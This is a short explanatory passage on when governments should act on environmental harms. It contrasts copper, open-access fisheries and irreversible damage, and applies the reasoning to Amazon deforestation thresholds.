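If a substitute will arrive well before the harm and users bear their own losses, as with copper, governments can mostly leave the problem to the market. If a remedy exists but users don't pay for the damage, as with open-access fish, waiting for better technology is a mistake because the problem is the lack of a rule. If the harm may come first and would be permanent, the value of keeping options open justifies acting before the evidence is complete.

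The Amazon shows how to use these estimates together. Lovejoy and Nobre estimate that the remaining forest might begin to dry out once 20–25% of the original has been cleared. If farmers cleared another 0.2% of the original forest each year, the cleared share would rise from 17% to 20% in 15 years and to 25% in 40. No technology in prospect could replace the lost rain, the forest might not grow back for centuries, and much of the harm would fall on farmers far downwind who had no say in the clearing. If Brazil and its neighbours stopped clearing and the threshold turned out to be higher than 25%, they would have given up some pasture and soya unnecessarily, but they could still clear the land once they knew.
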